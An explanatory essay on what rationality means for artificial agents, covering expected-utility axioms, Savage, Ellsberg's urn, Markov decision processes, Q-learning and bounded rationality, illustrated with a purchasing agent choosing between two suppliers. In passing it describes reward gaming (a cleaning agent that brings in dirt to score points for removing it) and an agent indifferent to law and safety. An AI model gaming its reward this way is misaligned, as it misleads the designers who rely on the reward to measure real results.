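# What rationality means for artificial agents in engineering, science and business

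## What it means to call an artificial agent rational

An artificial agent is a system, usually a computer program or a robot, that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them. Such an agent is rational if it acts well given what it wants and believes. Artificial intelligence took this idea largely from philosophy, economics and psychology, and it has been central to the field for decades. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organised the field's most widely used textbook around it, and the chapter *Intelligent Agents* uses it to develop principles for designing successful agents. Engineers, scientists and businesses all speak of rational agents, but they use the idea for different purposes and test for rationality in different ways.

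For example, a firm might let an artificial agent choose one of two suppliers. Supplier A yields a sure profit of 60. Supplier B yields a profit of 100 with probability 0.8 and a loss of 50 with probability 0.2, perhaps because B's parts sometimes arrive too late to use. The rational choice depends on several things besides these numbers.

### Agents, beliefs and preferences

Researchers have never fully agreed on what counts as an agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the word through decades of papers. Some researchers required that an agent be mobile, others that it never knowingly communicate falsehoods, and a few that it be rational, which would make "irrational agent" a contradiction. Under a much broader textbook definition from 1999, an agent takes in sensory input and produces actions that affect its environment, usually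 in an interaction with no fixed end. The broader definition has a clear advantage here because it includes agents that choose badly.

An agent's policy is the rule by which it turns what it has observed into an action. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the computer scientist Ian Foster (2026) separates systems that carry out a policy from systems that generate one. A program that keeps a cluster of computers in a desired state follows corrective steps that a developer wrote beforehand. An agent built on a large language model can start from a goal in ordinary language and work out a course of action while it runs. Foster's slogan is "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Foster grants that the distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a trained model is itself a fixed function and learning systems were surprising their designers before language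 models existed. Still, the distinction affects who is responsible for a choice. If a developer wrote "never risk a loss" into a purchasing script, the choice of A is the developer's. If the agent gets only two quotations and an instruction to choose, the quality of the decision depends on how the agent handles the 0.8 and the 0.2.

An agent's environment is everything outside it that affects the results of its actions. The mathematician Lionel Levine describes the usual formal model in *Math for AI safety* (2026). At each step the environment is in some state z, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation x, which gives partial and noisy information about z, and takes an action a. Its history h is the record of all its observations and actions, and its policy π(a | h) gives the probability that it takes action a after history h. Its belief is a probability distribution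 over the possible states.

For the purchasing agent, the hidden state is whether B will deliver on time, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 that it will. New evidence should change that probability. Suppose the agent learns that B has just missed a delivery to another customer, and that such misses are three times as common before a failure as before a success. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, divides the odds of success by three, so they fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, a probability of about 0.57. An agent that kept its estimate at 0.8 after learning this would be making an error in its beliefs, even before it chose an action.

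The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a preference, roughly, as taking one option to be more desirable or choice-worthy than another. It notes that many economists treat preferences as nothing more than patterns in what someone chooses, while most philosophers treat them as judgements that explain the choices. On the economists' view, the purchasing agent has a preference as soon as it places an order, but on the philosophers' view it has one only if a judgement inside it explains the order. Whether AI systems have such internal states is disputed. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target state or rankings of such states. It argues that, by these definitions, there are good reasons to view many AI systems as having both, but acknowledges critics who regard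 such talk as a useful way of describing mere mechanism.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes according to how much the agent prefers them. These numbers need not track money. A ranking alone is not enough to settle the supplier question, because a cautious buyer and a bold one both rank a profit of 100 above a profit of 60, and that above a loss of 50, but they differ over how much better one outcome is than another. A loss of 50 may be a nuisance to a large firm but far worse than the other two outcomes for a firm that would then miss its payroll. Decision theorists therefore distinguish ordinal utilities, which give only the order of outcomes, from cardinal utilities, which also give the relative size of the gaps between them. Under the orthodox theory, an agent with cardinal utilities should pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities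 of the action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

### Belief, action and ends

An agent can fail in its beliefs or in how it acts on them, so philosophers separate epistemic rationality, which concerns belief, from practical rationality, which concerns action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of someone who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, when it contains petrol. Mixing the contents with tonic fits what the person wants and believes, but it is a terrible idea. Levine gives a similar example of a pizza drone that sets the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone's action follows properly from its belief, so the repair has to start with the map.

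A bad result proves even less, because an agent that chooses B on well-founded odds and loses 50 may simply have been unlucky. Under the textbook definition, as given in course notes from the National University of Singapore (NUS), a rational agent selects, for every possible sequence of observations, the action that it can expect to do best by its performance measure, given the evidence and its built-in knowledge. Because the standard is expected performance, a rational agent can be unlucky and need not be omniscient.

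Instrumental rationality is choosing good means to ends that the agent takes as given. In *Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Jonathan Way says that if a person decides to give up smoking, it would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all. David Hume held that reason can go no further than this, because a desire cannot itself be contrary to reason. Others find that hard to accept, and the Encyclopedia gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. He acts coherently when he presses the button, but those who think that some ends are worth pursuing and others are not will deny that he does what he ought to do.

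Decision theory does not address this dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theory a "minimal account of rationality" that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Most AI engineering has worked within the same limits. Müller (2023), in *Philosophy of AI*, describes AI on this standard model as having only instrumental intelligence, since people supply the goals and the machine looks for ways to reach them. General intelligence, Müller argues, would include reflection on which goals to pursue. A firm may prefer a purchasing agent that does not reflect on its goals. But if B's profit depended on forged safety certificates, an agent could choose B and still be instrumentally faultless, provided its utility function included neither the law nor the customers' safety.

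Instrumental rationality is also easy to confuse with coherence, which is consistency among an agent's probabilities or preferences, whatever their content. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Lara Buchak points out that people describe decision theory sometimes as a theory of instrumental rationality and sometimes as a theory of coherence, and that the two are not obviously equivalent. The instruction to maximise expected utility can be read narrowly, as requiring an agent to maximise the expectation of its actual utility function, or widely, as requiring only that its preferences fit some utility function. An agent could meet the wide requirement by changing what it wants. For example, a purchasing agent that stopped pursuing profit and consistently favoured suppliers with short names would meet it but be of no use to the firm.

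### Norms and descriptions

The same formula can serve as a norm, which states how an agent should choose, or as a description of how it does choose, and this causes a good deal of confusion. *How Do Artificial Agents Make Decisions in Light of Visual Data?* (2026) reports an experiment that applies a norm. AI agents look at a chart, infer from it the chance of winning a lottery, and decide whether to bet. The study counts a decision as rational when expected benefits outweigh costs. In one example, a game costs 60 dollars and offers an 80 per cent chance of winning 100, so the expected return is 0.8 × 100 − 60 = 20 dollars and the rational decision is to play.

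An agent that declines the bet violates this norm, but the refusal would be evidence against the formula only if the formula were meant to predict what agents do. The norm in the experiment is also defined in dollars rather than utilities. A refusal might therefore come from misreading the chart or reasoning poorly, but it might equally come from a dislike of risk that a different utility function would justify.

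Buchak adds a third use of decision theory, interpretation, which falls between the normative and descriptive uses. A woman might generally take an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50 per cent, but one day leave it at home although she thinks rain is almost certain. An interpreter infers from the general pattern how much she minds getting wet, and treats the exception as a mistake. The interpreter assumes that she is roughly rational in order to work out what she believes and wants. Descriptive theorists, mostly psychologists and economists, assume less rationality and build people's systematic departures from expected utility into their models.

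### What engineers, scientists and businesses want from the idea

For engineers, rationality is mainly a target to build towards. In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) described the aim of AI as a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics. Parkes told Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, that the shared idea of rationality leads AI researchers to start by asking what the objectives are, what to optimise, and what is known about the world.

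*The role of rationality in modern robotics* (Sciascia, 2026), an interview with the MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, describes more practical benefits of rationality. A robot that explicitly represents its own uncertainty can act conservatively when outcomes are unclear, or gather information first. People can also inspect its beliefs and goals. But Kaelbling does not want robots to reason everything through, because ready-made policies are faster for routine cases.

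*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) treats rationality as a matter of degree in agents that learn from reward. It defines a perfectly rational action and the value an agent loses by doing something else, then adds up these losses over a whole run of decisions to measure how far the agent falls short of perfect rationality.

Scientists study an agent that already exists and try to explain or predict what it does. Levine recommends what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had goals and beliefs because this helps to predict its behaviour. When an AI agent books the wrong flight, Levine observes, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. But the same behaviour can fit many combinations of beliefs and goals. A purchasing agent that picks A may accept the 0.8 figure and be averse to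 the loss, or it may be indifferent to risk and believe that B is far less reliable than advertised. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter would need more than a single order and would have to vary the odds and the profits to see when the agent's choice changes.

Businesses care whether an agent is rational because they want to delegate decisions to it. The person or firm an agent acts for, called its principal, needs some reason to trust choices it won't make itself. In 2015, David Parkes wondered how norms would change if buying something meant letting "my software agent talk to your software agent", as reported in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning*. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), which compares the legal, scientific and industrial meanings of "agent", notes that fiduciary relations, in which one party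 must serve another's interests, place demanding obligations on AI agents. Decision theory contains no such obligation, since an agent can maximise expected utility for any ends, but it matters a great deal to the principal whose ends they are.

### A word without an agreed definition

With such different purposes, the definitions unsurprisingly differ too. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed the field in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and found no unified definition of a rational agent. A rational decision might be the one closest to what a human would make, the one with the best outcome, or one that reaches a good outcome as fast as possible. Their comparison of four disciplines shows where some of this variety comes from.

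| Discipline | What determines rationality | What counts as irrational |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Optimal outcome | An action that does not maximise expected utility |
| Economics | Maximising utility | The same, or inconsistent preferences |
| Philosophy | Logical reasoning | Unjustified or inconsistent beliefs or actions |
| Psychology | Contested | Cognitive biases and rules of thumb, though this too is contested |

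Whether an action counts as rational can depend on the definition used. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi give the example of learning agents that explore by taking random actions, which look irrational on their own but can lead to better results later. The problem is sharper with language models. Developers train them, at least at first, to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, but people judge the output as they would judge human speech. A model can therefore predict very well and still produce text that seems irrational to a reader. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call this the GenAI Evaluation Paradox, though it is perhaps better understood as a reason to state which goal a test measures.

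The question was still open in autumn 2025, when MIT started a new course on it, taught by Kaelbling and the philosopher Brian Hedden. According to the official description, MIT's *C41 AI and Rationality*, the course covers both how to design artificial systems as rational agents and what AI research can reveal about human rationality. The description also says that theories of ideal rationality demand things that neither people nor computers can manage, such as updating probabilities instantaneously. MIT's article on the course, *The philosophical puzzle of rational artificial intelligence*, refers to a "disputed definition" and quotes Hedden as saying that students are not given a body of doctrine to memorise. One undergraduate course is slight evidence about a whole field, but one of its students, Junior Okoroafor, remarked that putting each field's meaning of rationality into a formal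 framework made clear which assumptions the fields shared and which they did not. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from differing assumptions that nobody had written down.

Some disagreements about what makes an agent rational will remain even with clearer definitions. Researchers still dispute whether a capable agent must maximise expected utility or could choose by some other rule and be no worse off. They need experiments to find out whether today's language models choose coherently, for example by keeping the same preference when an offer is reworded. It is also an open question whether anyone can judge an agent's choice rational from the probabilities and profits alone, without knowing the firm, the market and how long the agent had to decide.

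## Rationality as maximising expected utility

In its strongest form, decision theory defines a rational agent as one whose choices always maximise expected utility. Utility here is a scale that a theorist can construct from the agent's own preferences if they are consistent enough. It does not mean money, pleasure or anything else the agent ought to accumulate. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated the consistency conditions and proved that the scale exists whenever preferences meet them.

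Their theory is about lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Supplier B is a lottery that pays 100 with probability 0.8 and −50 with probability 0.2, and supplier A is one that pays 60 for certain. In the usual notation, X ≽ Y means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y, X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X, and X ∼ Y means that it is indifferent between them. The expression pX + (1 − p)Y stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise.

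### The four axioms

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | Its comparisons never run in a circle | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Continuity | Some gamble between a better and a worse option is exactly as good as the option in the middle | If X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ∼ Y for some p from 0 to 1 |
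| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison leaves it unchanged | X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p above 0 |

Completeness is a more demanding requirement than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between teaching two more people to read and helping two more people to reach the age of sixty. An agent might have no view on this, and many philosophers think rationality does not require it to form one. Completeness is easier to satisfy for a purchasing agent that compares profits in a single currency. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences would be a "money pump", because it would pay for a series of trades that left it with what it started with. Philosophers dispute how much such arguments prove.

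Under continuity, no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. Many people say they would accept no risk of death for 10 dollars. As the Encyclopedia points out, the same people would presumably cross a street, at a small risk of death, to pick up a 10-dollar note they had dropped.

Suppose the firm prefers A to B, then learns that it will toss a coin and cancel the order if the coin lands tails. Independence means that it should still prefer A to B if the order goes ahead, because cancellation would be the same whichever it chose.

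In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a case in which many people reject this. They prefer a sure 2,400 dollars to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400. If u(0) = 0, the first choice implies that 0.34u(2400) is greater than 0.33u(2500), and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both.

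One defence is to describe the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a sure 2,400 involves regret, so it may be worse than simply winning nothing. But, as the Encyclopedia notes, a theorist could excuse any violation this way, and the standard would then give no guidance because no choice could violate it.

### From the axioms to a utility scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that

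L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ).

Here xᵢ are the possible outcomes of lottery L and pᵢ their probabilities.

The proof replaces every outcome with a gamble between the best outcome, b, and the worst, w. By continuity, each outcome x has some probability u(x) such that the agent is indifferent between x and a gamble that gives b with probability u(x) and w otherwise. Now take a lottery that gives each prize xᵢ with probability pᵢ. By independence, replacing each prize with its matching gamble makes the lottery no better or worse for the agent. The new lottery has two stages, but the theory assumes that the agent cares only about the overall chances, so it is equivalent to a single gamble that gives b with probability Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) and w otherwise. Independence also ensures that the agent prefers a larger chance of b to a smaller one. The agent therefore ranks lotteries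 by Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ), their expected utility.

The weighted average is thus a conclusion of the theorem, not an assumption. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) lists only completeness, transitivity and continuity as the conditions for this result, but the swapping step also requires independence. An agent with Allais's preferences can meet all three listed conditions and still not maximise the expected value of any utility function.

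The zero and the unit of the utility scale can be chosen freely. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + c for any positive number a and any number c, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Outcomes therefore have no absolute utility. These numbers alone also cannot be used to compare how strongly two agents feel. Two people may rank every lottery identically even though one finds the worst option agonising and the best delightful, while the other finds them all bad and only slightly different.

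The theorem also does not depend on how an agent makes its choices. An agent that looks up each decision in a consistent table satisfies the theorem's conditions just as well as one that multiplies utilities by probabilities.

### Choosing between the suppliers

Supplier B has an expected profit of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−50) = 70, while Supplier A offers a certain profit of 60. A buyer whose utility increases linearly with profit should therefore choose B.

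A more cautious buyer might have these utilities:

| Profit | −50 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1 |

The numbers come from questions of the kind used in the proof. This buyer says that an 88 per cent chance of gaining 100, with a loss of 50 otherwise, is exactly as good as a sure 60. The expected utility of A is therefore 0.88 and that of B is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, so the buyer should choose A. A sure 40 also has a utility of 0.80, so B is worth a sure 40 to this buyer, who would give up 30 of B's expected profit to avoid the risk.

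Rescaling the utilities changes none of this. If the buyer multiplies every utility by 150 and subtracts 50, the worst and best outcomes score −50 and 100, the same as their profits. B then scores 70 and A scores 82, which is higher than A's profit of 60 because the buyer is cautious.

### Probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. A firm rarely has that luxury, since nobody hands it the true chance that a supplier will be late. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive the probabilities, as well as the utilities, from the agent's preferences. Savage separated states, which the agent cannot control, from outcomes, which it cares about, and treated an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. The philosopher Johanna Thoma notes that tables of this kind have been standard ever since:

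| | B can deliver on time | B cannot deliver on time |
|---|---|---|
| Buy from A | 60 | 60 |
| Buy from B | 100 | −50 |

An observer can find out how likely the firm thinks it is that B can deliver by offering it a prize and letting it choose which event wins the prize. Suppose the firm would rather bet on B delivering than on drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls when 79 are red, but would rather bet on the red ball when 81 are. Its probability that B can deliver then lies between 0.79 and 0.81, and finer comparisons narrow the range.

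This method works if the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms. The agent must rank all acts completely and transitively. When comparing two acts, it must ignore any state in which they have the same outcome. Savage called this condition the sure-thing principle, and it plays the role of independence. How much the agent likes an outcome must not depend on the state in which it occurs, and the size of the prize must not affect which event the agent prefers to bet on. The remaining, more technical axioms require that the agent not be indifferent among all acts and that there be events of arbitrarily small probability. If an agent satisfies all the axioms, exactly one probability function P fits its preferences, together with a utility function u whose zero and unit are again arbitrary. The agent ranks each act f by Σ P(s) u(f(s)), summed over the states s.

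Savage's result depends on strong assumptions about the agent. His proof requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones. If one outcome is "B's late parts stop the production line", the firm must have a preference about an act that produces this outcome when B delivers on time. The states must also be independent of the acts. If a large order would overload B, the firm cannot use "on time" and "late" as its states. It could use B's capacity to handle large orders instead, but then, as the Encyclopedia observes, whoever draws up the table must already know some of the beliefs that the method was supposed to reveal. Richard Jeffrey's later theory lets probabilities depend on the act, but an agent's preferences may then no longer determine a single probability function. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about which kinds of dependence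 should count.

### How AI took over the definition

The textbook definition of a rational agent, which is based on expected performance, is close to Savage's. According to CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on research papers, Russell calls the ideal of always maximising expected utility "perfect rationality".

Engineers use the theory in the opposite direction from Savage, who derived a utility function from an agent's preferences. They start with a utility function and build an agent to maximise it. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) describe the usual method as encoding the desired behaviour in an objective function, whose expected value the agent must then optimise. They call Savage's theory the de facto theory of rationality in AI.

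Most artificial agents also choose more than once. A firm that orders parts every month has to consider how this month's order will affect later ones. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s and actions a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a) for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

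r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and so on.

This is still an expected-utility problem, but the outcomes are whole histories, and the utility of a history is its discounted total of rewards. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms do not imply that utility adds up over time in this way, so the modeller has to assume that it does.

Comparing every possible plan over many months would be hopeless. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman showed that an agent can instead solve the problem one step at a time. Let V(s) be the highest expected total that the agent can achieve starting from state s. Then

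V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states. According to this equation, the value of a state is the reward from the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead.

For example, suppose that a loss of 50 would make the firm miss its payroll and close, after which it earns nothing. Let γ be 0.9 and let the reward be the profit, so the buyer is risk-neutral. If the firm always buys from A, its value while open satisfies V = 60 + 0.9V, so V = 600. Buying from B this month and from A afterwards would be worth 70 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 600 = 502. The firm should therefore buy from A every month, although B has the higher expected profit in any single month. If a loss did no lasting harm, always buying from B would be the better policy, worth 700.

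If the agent cannot observe the state, as in Levine's model, the equation uses the agent's probability distribution over the states instead.

An agent can solve the Bellman equation directly only if it knows the probabilities and rewards. Reinforcement learning methods let an agent learn from experience instead. In Q-learning, a common version, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards a target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), which is the reward it received plus the discounted value of its best next action. Suppose the estimate for B is 500 and the fraction is 0.1. If B then fails and the firm closes, the target is −50, and the estimate falls to 500 + 0.1 × (−50 − 500) = 445.

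### Reward in training and the trained system's utility

Naudé treats reward functions and loss functions as equivalent to utility functions, with the sign reversed for losses because training minimises them. This is reasonable for a program that stores its reward function and calculates the expected reward before each choice, but it does not follow for a system whose behaviour is the product of training.

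During training, an algorithm scores a system's outputs and adjusts the system's internal numbers so that outputs with better scores become more likely. The scoring usually stops when training does, leaving a policy that may respond to anything that accompanied reward during training. For example, a developer might reward a purchasing agent with the profit on each order, using past cases in which the more profitable supplier always quoted the shorter delivery time. An agent that chose by profit and an agent that chose only by delivery time would earn the same rewards in those cases. They would choose differently only when the slower supplier was more profitable, and a utility function that fitted the second agent's choices would rank delivery times, not profits.

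Similarly, training a language model to predict text reduces its prediction error, but it does not follow that the model would steer a conversation towards text that is easier to predict.

Ortega and colleagues point out that, for any policy, one can construct a function that the policy maximises. Finding such a function for a trained system therefore does not show what the system is aiming at, if anything. To learn that, a developer would have to test the system on cases in which the candidate aims would lead to different actions.

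The reward may also differ from what the designer wanted. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a cleaning agent that scores points for the amount of dirt it cleans up. A clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly remove it. The designer really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but that is harder than weighing the dirt.

### Why the definition appeals to its holders

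Supporters of the definition value it partly because it gives one standard for every task. Naudé quotes the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's view that all tasks requiring intelligence "can naturally be formulated as a maximization of some expected utility". Müller connects this tradition with Shane Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If the supporters are right, an engineer can compare a chess program with a purchasing agent by how close each comes to the best expected result on its own task.

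The definition also separates beliefs from aims. If the purchasing agent learns that B has missed a delivery elsewhere, it should change its probabilities, not its utilities. If a richer firm takes over the business, the new owner can change the utilities without changing the agent's beliefs about suppliers. Engineers can trace mistakes more easily because they can check the probabilities and utilities separately.

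Expected utility theory also makes precise predictions. If the profits stay fixed, the cautious buyer should switch to B once B's chance of success rises above 0.88, and a buyer who cares only about expected profit should switch at about 0.73. Any buyer who prefers a profit of 100 to a loss of 50 and chooses B at 0.80 must also choose it at 0.85. If a buyer doesn't, no utility function can explain its choices, provided that the buyer believes the stated odds and that the outcomes are otherwise the same.

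The theory also explains why information is valuable. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent which maximises expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before choosing. Suppose the cautious buyer could learn for certain whether B will deliver on time. It would choose B in the 80 per cent of cases where B will be on time and A in the rest, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.976, compared with 0.88 from choosing A straight away.

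For many philosophers, though, the main argument is the theorems. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls them the most compelling arguments for the principle because they derive it from modest conditions that seem plausible on their own. Anyone who accepts the conditions must accept the principle, so critics have focused on cases where the conditions seem wrong.

### When the probabilities are unknown

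The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* divides the orthodox theory into a utility function, a probability function and a rule for combining them, and notes that each rival theory rejects at least one of these. Allais's case challenges the rule. Daniel Ellsberg made the best-known challenge to the probability function in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

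An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn pays 100 dollars if it wins and nothing if it loses. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they had probabilities for the colours, the first preference would mean that red was more probable than black, and the second would mean the opposite. Changing the utility function doesn't remove this contradiction, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs.

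Ellsberg argued that such choices are deliberate and orderly, and that many reasonable people do not want to change them. Among the theorists he tested with the urns, Paul Samuelson followed the axioms, but Savage violated them when Ellsberg last tested him.

Ellsberg also proposed a rule that fits these choices. The agent considers every probability distribution it finds possible, picks out its best estimate and has a degree of confidence ρ in that estimate, from 0 to 1. It then chooses the option with the highest value of

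ρ × (expected utility on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility on any possible distribution).

Suppose winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, and the best estimate is that the three colours are equally likely. A bet on red is then worth 1/3, and a bet on black is worth ρ/3, because there may be no black balls. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3, and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth (1 + ρ)/3. Whenever ρ is less than 1, the rule gives the choices that most people make. When ρ is 1, it becomes ordinary expected utility. When ρ is 0, the agent considers only the worst case. This rule is known as maxmin expected utility, and the Encyclopedia calls it arguably much too cautious.

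Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, replied in 1961 with an argument based on a coin toss. In one gamble, heads gives a bet on red and tails a bet on "black or yellow", the two bets that most people prefer. In the other, heads gives a bet on black and tails a bet on "red or yellow", the two bets that most people reject. Both gambles have a one-half chance of winning whatever colour is drawn, so Raiffa concluded that there was no good reason for the original preferences. Ellsberg answered that the coin either changed the problem or failed to make the orthodox choices compelling. His answer has some force, since the coin removes the uncertainty that people were trying to avoid.

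Al-Najjar and Weinstein raise a more serious objection in *The ambiguity aversion literature*. They argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as paying attention to irrelevant sunk costs or avoiding information. The urn shows how an agent can come to avoid information. An agent that looks only at the worst case prefers "black or yellow", whose chance of winning is known to be 2/3, to "red or yellow", whose chance could be as low as 1/3. Suppose someone offers to tell it, before it bets, whether the ball is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the chance of red is at least 1/3, while the chance of black could be zero, so the agent will bet on "red or yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets win. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing "red or yellow", the bet it likes less, so the agent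 prefers not to be told. An agent that maximises expected utility never avoids information for this reason.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these results come from basic trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown. In the urn example, the agent refuses to look so that it can keep to its plan, because it expects the information to change its later choice in a way it now opposes. It does not think the information is bad in itself. Its refusal is therefore understandable, but a firm would still have reason to worry about a purchasing agent that turned down free reports on its suppliers.

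Naudé suggests that the problem matters less for AI, because developers can select agents that do not share the human dislike of unknown odds. This addresses how machines will behave, but Ellsberg asked how an agent ought to behave, and a developer still has to decide what a purchasing agent should do about a supplier with little or no record. Suppose 0.8 is only the best estimate for B, and the true figure could be as low as 0.6. For a buyer who cares only about expected profit, B is worth 70 on the estimate and 40 at worst, compared with a sure 60 from A. The buyer chooses B under expected utility and A under maxmin. It chooses B under Ellsberg's rule only if its confidence in the estimate is greater than two thirds.

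## How engineers define rationality for machines with limited computing

A firm can quickly compare two suppliers of a single part. But if it needs 60 different parts, can buy each from either supplier, and gets discounts that depend on the whole set of orders, it has 2⁶⁰ ways to place the orders. A computer that checked a million of them every second would need more than 36,000 years to check them all. Clever methods can shorten many searches of this kind, but not all.

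Planning over time is often harder still. According to Ortega and colleagues, efficient algorithms can find the best policy for a Markov decision process when the agent knows the probabilities and rewards, but no efficient algorithm can find the exact best policy when the agent has to learn them or cannot observe the state. A real purchasing agent usually faces both difficulties. Memory is a problem too. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, points out that decision theory's axioms require probabilities and utilities for infinitely many possibilities, which no finite memory can hold.

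The world also changes while an agent calculates. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write about their ideas, gives the example of someone who sees a pedestrian in the path of a car. Deciding to pull the pedestrian away is not much use if it takes more than a few seconds. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) concluded that perfectly rational agents exist only in trivial environments.

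Engineers have looked for standards of rationality that a machine with limited computing power could meet. These standards differ mainly in whether they apply to an agent's act, the deliberation behind it, or the program that produced both.

### Settling for a good enough option

The economist Herbert Simon made the best-known early proposal. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, published in the 1950s, he questioned the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has stable preferences and can compute which available option is best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted an account of rational behaviour that fitted the information and computing capacity organisms actually have.

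Simon's alternative was satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. A purchasing agent with an aspiration level of 55 that looked at supplier A first would take the sure 60 and never consider B. The standard applies to the act, but requires only that it reach the aspiration level, so the agent does not need to know how good the other options were.

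The threshold is difficult to set. Suppose that each new quotation costs the firm 2 to obtain and is equally likely to offer any profit from 0 to 100. If the best offer so far is r, one more quotation will improve on it by an average of (100 − r)²/200. This equals the cost of 2 when r is 80, so a risk-neutral buyer should keep asking until it has an offer of at least 80. If each quotation cost 8, the buyer should stop at 60. In this case, satisficing with the right threshold is the best possible policy.

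Russell and Subramanian accept that researchers have calculated the best aspiration levels for certain problems. They object that this work adjusted the aspiration level and left the rest of the agent's design fixed. It therefore described many real decision-makers well but gave engineers no general method for designing one.

### Counting the cost of deliberation

I. J. Good, who had proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility, distinguished two types of rationality in 1971. Type I is ordinary expected-utility maximisation, and type II is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". An agent is type II rational if no other combination of thinking and acting would have given it higher expected utility, once the time and resources used in thinking are counted.

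Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the resulting problem as a balance between the quality of a choice and the cost of making it. The supplier example shows how to strike this balance. A risk-neutral buyer who chooses straight away should pick B, for an expected profit of 70. Now suppose the buyer could run an analysis that reveals whether B will deliver on time. In the 80 per cent of cases where it will, the buyer chooses B and makes 100. In the rest it chooses A and makes 60. The expected profit is

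0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92,

so the analysis is worth 22. At a cost of 5 the buyer should run it, because 87 is more than 70. At a cost of 25 the buyer would be left with 67 and should simply order from B.

An analysis has no value if it cannot change the choice. Suppose a credit check would either raise the probability of delivery to 0.85 or lower it to 0.75. The risk-neutral buyer prefers B whenever that probability is above about 0.73, so it would order from B either way and should pay nothing for the check.

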